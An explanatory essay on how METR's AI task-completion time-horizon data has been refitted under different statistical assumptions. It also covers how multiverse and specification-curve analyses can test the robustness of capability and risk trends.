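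## AI time horizons: one dataset fitted many ways

Forecasts based on release date are quicker to check than forecasts based on size, because developers release new models every few weeks. The best-known trend of this kind is in the length of tasks that AI agents complete without help. The evaluation group METR fits this trend and publishes its results and analysis code. Several outsiders have refitted the same data under other assumptions.

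### From task results to a doubling time

A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. METR estimates how long a task takes people by timing skilled professionals and taking the geometric mean of their successful attempts. When it has no reliable times for a task, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

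In the first stage of the analysis, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the human time for that task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β). If h is 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes when β is 1 but less than 4 minutes when β is 0.5. The 80% horizon is calculated from h and β, so it is not an independent measurement. Thomas Kwa of METR has pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model does better on long tasks that it rarely completes.

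In the second stage, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release date. If the line rises by two doublings a year, the doubling time is six months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the first stage does not use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

METR published its first result in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from about 170 to 228. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16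 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the series for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

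### Which models are on the line

METR's trend describes the frontier, the models with the longest horizons when they were released. A fit to every model would measure something different, because developers also release small, cheap models that are not meant to be the most capable. Dror Poleg, who charts the series from METR's results file, uses a running maximum, which includes a model only if its horizon is longer than that of every earlier model.

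This rule selects models by their scores, which introduces some bias. Suppose three models have the same true horizon of 10 hours, and each estimate has a 95% interval extending a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest of the three estimates will typically be about 13.5 hours. The real effect is smaller because METR tests all the models on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. But the bias grows as the estimates get noisier, and the newest estimates are the noisiest, so the recent trend may look slightly too steep.

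The frontier also includes only models that METR has measured. METR says it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases. After the May update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

The other end of the line has only a few very old models, which gives them a lot of leverage. METR did not rerun models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so its long-run trend combines new horizons for recent models with the original horizons for older ones such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. For example, suppose there are 13 models spaced roughly like METR's, with one each in early 2019, mid-2020 and early 2022, about when OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and ten at equal intervals from early 2023 to early 2026. The 2019 model has a leverage of 0.49, compared with 0.12 for the 2022 model. If the horizon doubles every seven months, removing a 2019 model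 that is one doubling away from the line changes the slope by about 10%, while removing a 2022 model the same distance away changes it by about 2%.

Kwa argues that it does not matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds, because the slope is similar either way. In the 13-model example, using 3 seconds instead of 0.5 would lengthen the doubling time from about 6.6 to 7.5 months. This supports Kwa's point, at least for a trend that covers the whole period.

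### How far one model's horizon can move

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, examined the first stage in March 2026. He began with an error that METR had just corrected, a regularisation term in the fitting program that penalised steep curves. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

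He then tried other reasonable assumptions. Most of his examples use Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to these assumptions. The table shows how its two horizons change. Some of the values are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
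| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Use the same β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Counting the short tasks as solved overstates the model's performance, yet it lowers the 50% horizon by a quarter. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it can fit a few careless failures there only if the whole curve becomes shallower. A shallower curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the curve at the long end.

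Barry tried about a dozen curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. He tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of similar tasks, leaving out one group at a time. The logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best, so METR's standard method, which estimates a separate β for each model, was probably fitting some noise.

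Restricting the analysis to private tasks raises the same exclusion problem as in earlier sections. Of the 228 tasks, 34 were publicly available, and developers could have trained on them. Removing them changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 12 hours to 7. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench's five long machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and the model was also good at similar tasks elsewhere. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter, but he also says it would have been reasonable to use only private tasks from the start.

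To correct for noise in the human times, he first estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest task times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. He then added more noise to the data in steps, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This method is rough. Doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, so he cannot rule out any correction from 0% to 60%.

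Barry correctly concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate within METR's confidence interval, but that interval is very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours. Combining two of Barry's adjustments moves the estimate to the bottom of that range. With two of the other curves, the same combination gives 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the range.

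These changes are smaller when measured in time. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, cutting a model's horizon by 20% moves it back about six weeks on the trend, and cutting it by 40% moves it back about three months. The changes affect the slope only if they affect new models more than old ones, which many of them do. With a 4.2-month doubling time, the horizon would double 5.7 times in two years. If the last horizon had to be cut by 40% and the first were right, it would have doubled only 5.0 times, and the doubling time would be 4.8 months.

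### Equal multiples and unequal progress

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve that had the same shape for every model. Their main version also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and let similar tasks share some of that difference.

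They found that difficulty for the models is nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by 1 unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by 0.2. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one then takes a gain in ability of about 0.7 units, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on METR's chart.

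Their two fits predicted results on held-out tasks better than the logistic curve with a shared β, by all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The fits nearly coincided for the strongest models.

They also found that repeated attempts at the same task were less informative than METR's method assumes. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than testing it on eight different tasks.

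Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled it to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R-squared 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat region, so its published horizons seem to track ability more closely than they track human time. This supports the steady rise but makes the horizons' units harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that longer tasks may contain other flat or steep regions, which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

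Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as degrees Celsius are, so a claim that capability itself is growing exponentially depends on the scale. This objection does not apply to METR's trend if readers take it literally, as a statement about how long the tasks in one collection take humans.

### Four trajectories and two kinds of 80%

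Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, combined both stages into one Bayesian model that estimates every task's difficulty and every AI's ability together. He then fitted the model with four possible paths for ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic and a power law allow faster growth, and a saturating curve levels off.

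All four fitted the data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. The table shows when Moss's fits would reach horizons of one month and 125 years. Some forecasters use the 125-year horizon as the threshold for an AI that can automate coding. Brackets show 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

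| Path of ability | One month, 50% success | 125 years, 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

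The straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months at the nearer threshold and by more than two and a half years at the further one. Each interval is calculated on the assumption that its own path is right, so none includes this difference. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

The projected date for a one-month time horizon also depends on how a month is defined. METR uses 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, and at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in September 2027. His later dates fit a calendar month of about 720 hours better, and using that definition moves the date back by nine months, to June 2028.

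A METR staff member replied in the comments that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly faster power law. Moss refitted the curves to all the available data and still found little difference between them, although the oldest models introduced a bend that no single smooth curve fitted well.

Moss's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, is less well supported. It depends on what 80% means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty at a given length. If half the tasks of that length are harder and it has a 35% chance on each, and half are easier and it has a 97% chance on each, it will solve 66% of them on average. The length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks must therefore be shorter than the length at which it has an 80% chance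 on a task of average difficulty.

Moss first wrote that METR calculates the longer, average-task version. METR's staff answered that their curve is closer to the random-task version because they fit it to the results of all tasks, hard and easy. Moss then withdrew the statement. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss calculated about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one. A statistician working with METR had built another Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss's low figure came from treating errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

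### Where the recent trend begins

An analyst who thinks progress has sped up can fit a line only to models released after a chosen date, but the doubling time then depends on that date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared individual years on METR's original tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports fits to the newest models in the January revision. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted METR's 80% horizons from 2019 onwards.

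| Models fitted | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025, 80% horizons | 6.8 months (95% interval 6.0 to 7.8) | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |
| 2019 to April 2026 | 188 days, or 6.2 months | Poleg, from METR's file |
| 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days, or 4.2 months | Poleg, from METR's file |
| 2024 only | 185 days, or 6.1 months | Greenblatt |
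| January to August 2025 | 135 days, or 4.4 months | Greenblatt |
| 2024 and 2025, revised tasks | about 3.5 months | *METR Time Horizons* |

The window matters more than most of the modelling choices that Barry examined. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.5 months would reach 167 hours in March 2027 and 125 working years in 2030. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach those lengths in April 2028 and 2034.

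Readers can easily lose track of which period a doubling time was fitted to. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but the original figure was seven months. The four-month figure comes from later fits to newer models.

There was evidence for a break in the trend. In March 2025 METR suggested, based on only six models, that growth might have sped up in 2024, and later models supported this. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went slightly higher because the recent trend might be faster. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, starting from Opus 4.5, implies about 40 hours by the same date. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by February, and the November update put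 GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Moss's steeper trend was closer, although this is one comparison, with a noisy measure and a changed set of tasks.

The Chow test is a formal way to choose a break date. It compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a candidate date. Its statistic, F, is large if the two lines fit much better than the single line. If the analyst tries every date and keeps the one with the largest F, the usual p-value is too small, because some date will look like a break by chance.

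*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, using eight tasks and 24 human experts. Its main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time that the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a trend to 17 AI models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, and tried every split by release date that left at least three models on each side.

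The largest F-statistic was 26.5, for a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Before then the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54), and since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0). To get a p-value that accounts for the search over break dates, they generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and repeated the whole scan on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that large. They also re-estimated the break date in every resample when calculating the interval for the doubling time since the break. Fixing the date would have narrowed that interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

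This matters for their second score, the performance multiplier, which compares the quality of the model's final result with the expert's, regardless of computing time. Its largest F was 7.2, on the same date. The standard formula would give a p-value of about 0.008 for a date chosen in advance, so an analyst using it could have announced a significant acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the scan on series with no break, got a p-value of 0.12, and kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

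The same runs therefore show a nearly fivefold acceleration on one score and no clear acceleration on the other. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. This can happen when results improve slowly late in a run, because a slightly better model then matches the expert's final result much sooner. Neither score is wrong, but a forecaster has to decide which one matters. Putting the three-month doubling time into a published forecasting model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, in what Jaffe and Sherburn call a naive extrapolation.

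They checked the break in several other ways, and the typical doubling time after it stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every check. The break appeared in at least 91% of resamples in each check except the one that dropped the two newest models, where it appeared in 82%. But they resampled tasks and runs, not models, and all 17 models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the intervals do not account for how another developer's models might have changed the result. They also excluded three open-weight Chinese models as behind the frontier but kept GPT-5.4, which a running maximum would have dropped because it scored lower than the earlier GPT-5.2.

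Some assessments of a developer's own progress also use break dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured the 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI, an index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the interval for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3.

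A ratio of growth rates depends on which two periods it compares. METR's time horizons have grown about 1.5 times as fast since 2023 as over the whole series. The whole series includes the faster years since 2023, so the ratio to growth before 2023 must be larger. Outsiders cannot fully redo METR's analysis of Anthropic because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

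Other measures give mixed support for a general acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on such problems. It found none on a fourth metric, WeirdML V2, but that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

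### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Many critics have focused on the data instead of the curves. The January revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best models had nearly saturated even the expanded suite. With so few long tasks left that these models fail, a model's horizon depends on a handful of results.

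METR's staff have conceded much of this. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that people should take the published interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, at face value. He argued that errors in human completion times hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That factor is 13.3 doublings, so if METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and measured the shortest correctly, the slope would be only about 8% too steep.

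The defence is weaker for recent growth, because growth from 10 minutes to 12 hours is only 6.2 doublings. If all of the same error fell within that range, it would make the slope about 19% too steep. Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's similar concern that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Critics also question how METR turns human attempts into one number. METR ignores failed attempts because, it says, people often failed for unrelated reasons. It averages times using the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would make them about 25% longer. The people it hired were skilled but unfamiliar with the code, so someone who already knew a project would usually be faster. Kwa accepts that such conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but says consistency mattered more than the particular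 choice.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks. The public data cannot rule this out.

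Critics also say the tasks are tidier than real work. METR later found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, though with similar exponential growth. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The doubling time for software tasks therefore does not show how fast AI is improving at work that is hard to check.

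### Growth, levels and distant dates

All of these fits show rapid growth over the observed range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. A year later, even Barry's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 9 minutes, about six times as long as Sonnet's horizon, and METR's own estimate was 14 times as long. Barry's correction for noise made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so applying it to both models would not remove the rise. Most estimates of the doubling time are between six and seven months for the whole period since 2019, and close to four months for models since 2023.

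The horizon of any single model is much less certain. Among the newest models, a 20% difference between two horizons means little, as does a small change in ranking. Horizons at 80% success are even less certain, with estimates for one model ranging from 5 to 110 minutes. This uncertainty matters for safety if a harmful task needs a reliable agent. Kwa estimates that to measure horizons at 99% success, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

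Forecasts of when AI will reach time horizons of months or years depend mostly on assumptions that cannot be tested against the data. Kwa noted in January 2026 that the long-run trend predicted a one-month horizon in 2030. Starting from a horizon of one working week in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give a one-month horizon in mid-2027. In a well-known forecasting model, changing the constant that sets how much easier each doubling is than the one before can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. It is also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, because projects of that length involve other people and regular feedback, and the tasks behind METR's trend included neither.

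## Reporting every reasonable analysis

The outsiders who refitted METR's data did so after METR had made its claim, and each tried the alternatives that interested them. Researchers can test alternatives more systematically before they publish, by analyzing their own data under every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) named this method multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*.

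### From one survey to 120 data sets

Steegen et al. demonstrated the method on research by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had asked whether women's religious and political views change with fertility over the menstrual cycle. In a survey of 275 women, Durante et al. found that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). They found the same pattern in another survey of 502 women, and a similar one for several political views.

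A multiverse analysis begins by listing the choices made in turning raw answers into data, and the reasonable options for each. Steegen et al. listed five: which days count as fertile (five options), how to estimate the start of the next menstrual period (two options in the smaller survey, three in the larger), who counts as single (three), whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three), and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two).

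Each option needs a justification. Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. Steegen et al. justified their options by taking them, where possible, from other papers by Durante and her collaborators. This is a good standard because researchers can hardly call their own earlier methods unreasonable.

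For the smaller survey, the options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty of these were inconsistent, for example because they excluded women by one measure of cycle length but estimated the next period from the other. That left 120 versions of the data. The larger survey had 210. Steegen et al. ran the original statistical test on every version.

| Outcome | Original p-value | Versions of the data | Share with p < 0.05 |
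|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, smaller survey | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, larger survey | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |

The 6% for the smaller survey is about what one would expect if fertility had no effect. The results in the middle are harder to interpret, so Steegen et al. also printed the p-value for every combination in a grid. For social attitudes, the result depended mostly on how the analyst classified women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". The result was nearly always significant if these women counted as single, as in the original analysis, and never if they counted as in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the multiverses from 120 and 210 versions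 to 40 and 70. A similar grid for a risk trend could show whether the slope depends mainly on the choice of scorer, curve or model families.

### Comparing the results with shuffled data

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a closely related method that adds a statistical test for the whole set of analyses. They include an analysis only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. The logarithms of x + 1 and x + 1.1, for example, would count as one option. They then plot the estimates as a curve from lowest to highest, with marks below each estimate showing the choices that produced it.

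One of their examples was a claim by Jung and colleagues that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, because people take them less seriously. Jung and colleagues had dropped two hurricanes, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), after running the regressions with both included. They explained that the model fitted poorly with these storms included, because the death counts varied too much. However, a textbook by one of them suggests 35 ways to deal with that problem.

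Simonsohn and colleagues tried six exclusion rules, from keeping every storm to dropping the two deadliest and the three most damaging of the rest. Combining these rules with the other choices gave 1,728 analyses. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 37 of the analyses were statistically significant.

To find out how many significant results would occur by chance, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removes any link between names and deaths, and repeated all 1,728 analyses each time. In 425 of the shuffled data sets, at least 37 analyses were significant, so the p-value for the whole set of analyses was 0.85.

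In the real data, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates were positive, but the shuffle test gave a p-value of 0.156 for this agreement. Analyses of the same data tend to agree even when there is no effect, so if all 72 fits of a risk trend slope upwards, they may provide little more evidence than one fit does. According to the tutorial *Specification Curve Analysis*, Simonsohn and colleagues replaced the test on signs in their 2020 version with one on the average z-value, which also accounts for how strong each result is.

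The method can also support a finding. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications and found that those with distinctively Black names got fewer calls. Simonsohn and colleagues analyzed the data in 90 ways. All 90 estimates had the predicted sign, and 85 were statistically significant. Fewer than 0.2% of the shuffled data sets produced as many significant results.

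### Leaving out each family in turn

In a multiverse analysis of a risk trend, the most useful variation is often leave-one-family-out, which refits the trend with each model family excluded in turn. The table shows the results for the nine invented models, whose scores rise with size in families A and B and fall with size in C.

| Families in the fit | Slope per tenfold increase in size | Forecast at 1,000 billion parameters |
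|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.033 | 0.27 |
| B and C (without A) | 0 | 0.21 |
| A and C (without B) | 0 | 0.20 |
| A and B (without C) | 0.10 | 0.41 |

An analyst who removed one model at a time would not discover that the positive slope depends on having both rising families in the sample. The slope would stay positive, ranging from 0.015 to 0.066, and the trend would look fairly robust. When the analyst removes one model from C, the other two still pull the line down.

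Testing more sizes makes the single-model check even more reassuring. With five evenly spaced sizes per family on the same lines, removing one model would give slopes from 0.020 to 0.057, but removing a family would still give slopes from 0 to 0.10.

A shuffle test can account for the freedom to drop a family. The test keeps each family's three scores but assigns them to the three sizes in every possible order, which gives six orders per family and 216 arrangements in all. If the analyst had decided in advance to fit only A and B, a slope of 0.10 in either direction would occur by chance in two of the 36 arrangements of those families, or 5.6%. An analyst who can drop any one family, or none, will find such a slope in 32 of the 216 arrangements, or 14.8%, which is more than twice as often. The test only checks whether size matters within these families, so it cannot establish that a new family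 would follow the same trend.

Leaving out one model family at a time also helps in interpreting the real evaluation-awareness scores. The exponent for Manek's 11 models is −0.16, but it becomes −0.41 without Qwen 2.5, −0.13 without Llama 3.2 and −0.05 without Gemma 2. All four exponents are negative, but most of the decline depends on Gemma 2, whose scores differed between the two June papers. The scores are therefore only weak evidence for a general decline.

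### What independent analysts do with the same data

One researcher's list of options may not reflect how much other competent researchers would disagree. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured this disagreement in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. They gave 29 teams the same data on 146,028 pairs of players and referees, and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams had little reason to chase a significant result, because publication did not depend on it and they knew that others would see their work. They reviewed each other's methods before seeing any other team's results, and could then revise their own methods.

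The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. The median, 1.31, means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The teams' statistical expertise, their initial beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods each explained little of the variation.

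The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates were between 0.89 and 1.48, and the two highest had very wide confidence intervals, one from 0.11 to 78.66. Some of the narrowest intervals are more worrying. Two teams that did not account for players and referees appearing repeatedly in the data reported intervals of 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72, which do not overlap. Risk trends have the same problem when analysts treat models from one family as independent.

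Part of the variation came from the choice of covariates, the other variables an analyst adjusts for. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations. Ten adjusted for a player's league or club, although the data recorded these at only one date and the red cards came from whole careers. After one team leader noticed that this adjustment might explain some of the nonsignificant results, the organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their analyses without those variables and let them choose which version to report. The final count of 20 to nine may therefore reflect choices that teams made after seeing their results.

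Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger project in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. A chart reproduced in *The replication crisis* (2022), a news report on the project, includes 1,253 statistical models. Some found significant effects in each direction, and others found no significant effect.

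Breznau and colleagues then recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work. These decisions, together with the researchers' expertise and beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. A multiverse analysis with five or six named choices may therefore miss much of the variation between independent analysts. But the percentages from these projects do not carry over to risk trends, because these were complex social data with many possible covariates, and a fit of one score against model size leaves less room for disagreement.

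Li and colleagues did part of a multiverse analysis for scaling laws. They varied eight choices in their refits, mostly one at a time. Some made little difference, such as replacing a detailed count of training compute with the approximation 6·N·D, which had no visible effect. An analyst could reasonably leave that option out. Li and colleagues also repeated all the tests using checkpoints from the middle of training, and the fits then often agreed better when other choices changed. The effect of one choice can thus depend on another, which is the main reason to test choices in combination.

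### Objections to counting analyses

Analysts can pad a multiverse with bad analyses. Suppose six sound fits all show a risk rising with model size. An analyst who wants to play down the risk could add 18 fits that use a scorer too noisy to detect any trend, and the share of fits showing a rise would drop from 100% to 25%. An analyst who wants to exaggerate the risk could add near-copies of the most alarming fit.

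Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, describe a more general problem with multiverse methods, which assume that the options are arbitrary or equally reasonable. Researchers have little guidance on how to judge whether they are. Options can differ in how well they measure something, which effect they estimate and how precise they are. In a risk trend, a keyword rule that misreads refusals is a worse measure than a judge that agrees with human labels. Adjusting for release date estimates a different effect from not adjusting for it, and a test with 50 prompts is less precise than one with 400. The analyst should use the better option if there clearly is one. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend a multiverse when nobody knows which option is better, but only as exploration.

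By that standard, the four fits are not equally good estimates. An analyst with no sound reason to drop a family should report the fit to all three families as the main result, and use the three leave-one-family-out fits to show how much that result depends on each family.

An analyst could also choose the list of options to favour a particular answer. Simonsohn and colleagues concede that experts will draw up different lists and that no list will be complete, but argue that it is harder to rig a large set of analyses unnoticed than to pick one favourable result. This argument is persuasive as long as analysts justify each option and publish the data, since critics can then remove the options they reject and add their own.

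The spread of results is also not a probability. In the larger fertility survey, 42% of the analyses of religiosity were significant, but this does not mean the effect has a 42% chance of being real, because the percentage depends on how many options the analyst listed at each step. Steegen et al. say that a multiverse gives no single value for the strength of the evidence. They suggest averaging the p-values as a rough summary, but only where all the options seem plausible. The forecasts from 0.20 to 0.41 for the nine invented models are not a confidence interval, and the next family could easily fall outside that range.

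Finally, all the analyses can share the same flaw. Kaplan's team used too long a warmup for small models, and no combination of curves and weightings would have revealed this. A multiverse analysis also cannot establish that a trend continues beyond the data. König and colleagues point out that experiments on small models alone cannot settle whether a result holds at larger scale, so researchers have to test larger models.

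### What a paper on a risk trend should report

Li and colleagues turned the findings of their survey into a checklist for scaling papers, which has four parts:

- **The hypothesis:** the equation, its variables, the reasons for choosing it and the assumptions behind it.
- **Training:** how many models, their sizes, their data and settings, and how the authors counted parameters and compute.
- **Data collection:** which checkpoints the authors evaluated, on what measure, and whether they altered the raw scores.
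- **Fitting:** the algorithm, its starting point, whether the authors dropped any outliers, and how they checked the result.

The checklist would improve most papers. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 40 described how they trained their models, but only 29 described the evaluation, and most did not test the scaling law in any meaningful way. But researchers who study released models cannot answer many of the questions about training. The checklist also does not ask what the result would have been with any outliers included, and it has no question about model families. A paper on a risk trend should therefore also report:

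- Every model tested, with its family, size, version and score, including models left out of the fit. Developers keep some parameter counts secret, so the authors should mark any sizes that are estimates.
- Every exclusion, the reason for it, whether the authors had already seen the scores, and the slope and forecast with and without the excluded models. If the main claim depends on an exclusion, the abstract should mention it.
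- The number of families and the number of sizes in each, with the result of refitting the trend without each family.
- At least two plausible curves, how well each predicts the largest models when fitted to the smaller ones, and what each forecasts.
- An interval for the forecast itself, as well as for the slope, that allows for differences between families. Each curve needs its own interval.
- The scores, raw model outputs and analysis code, so that others can try a different scorer or a different fit.

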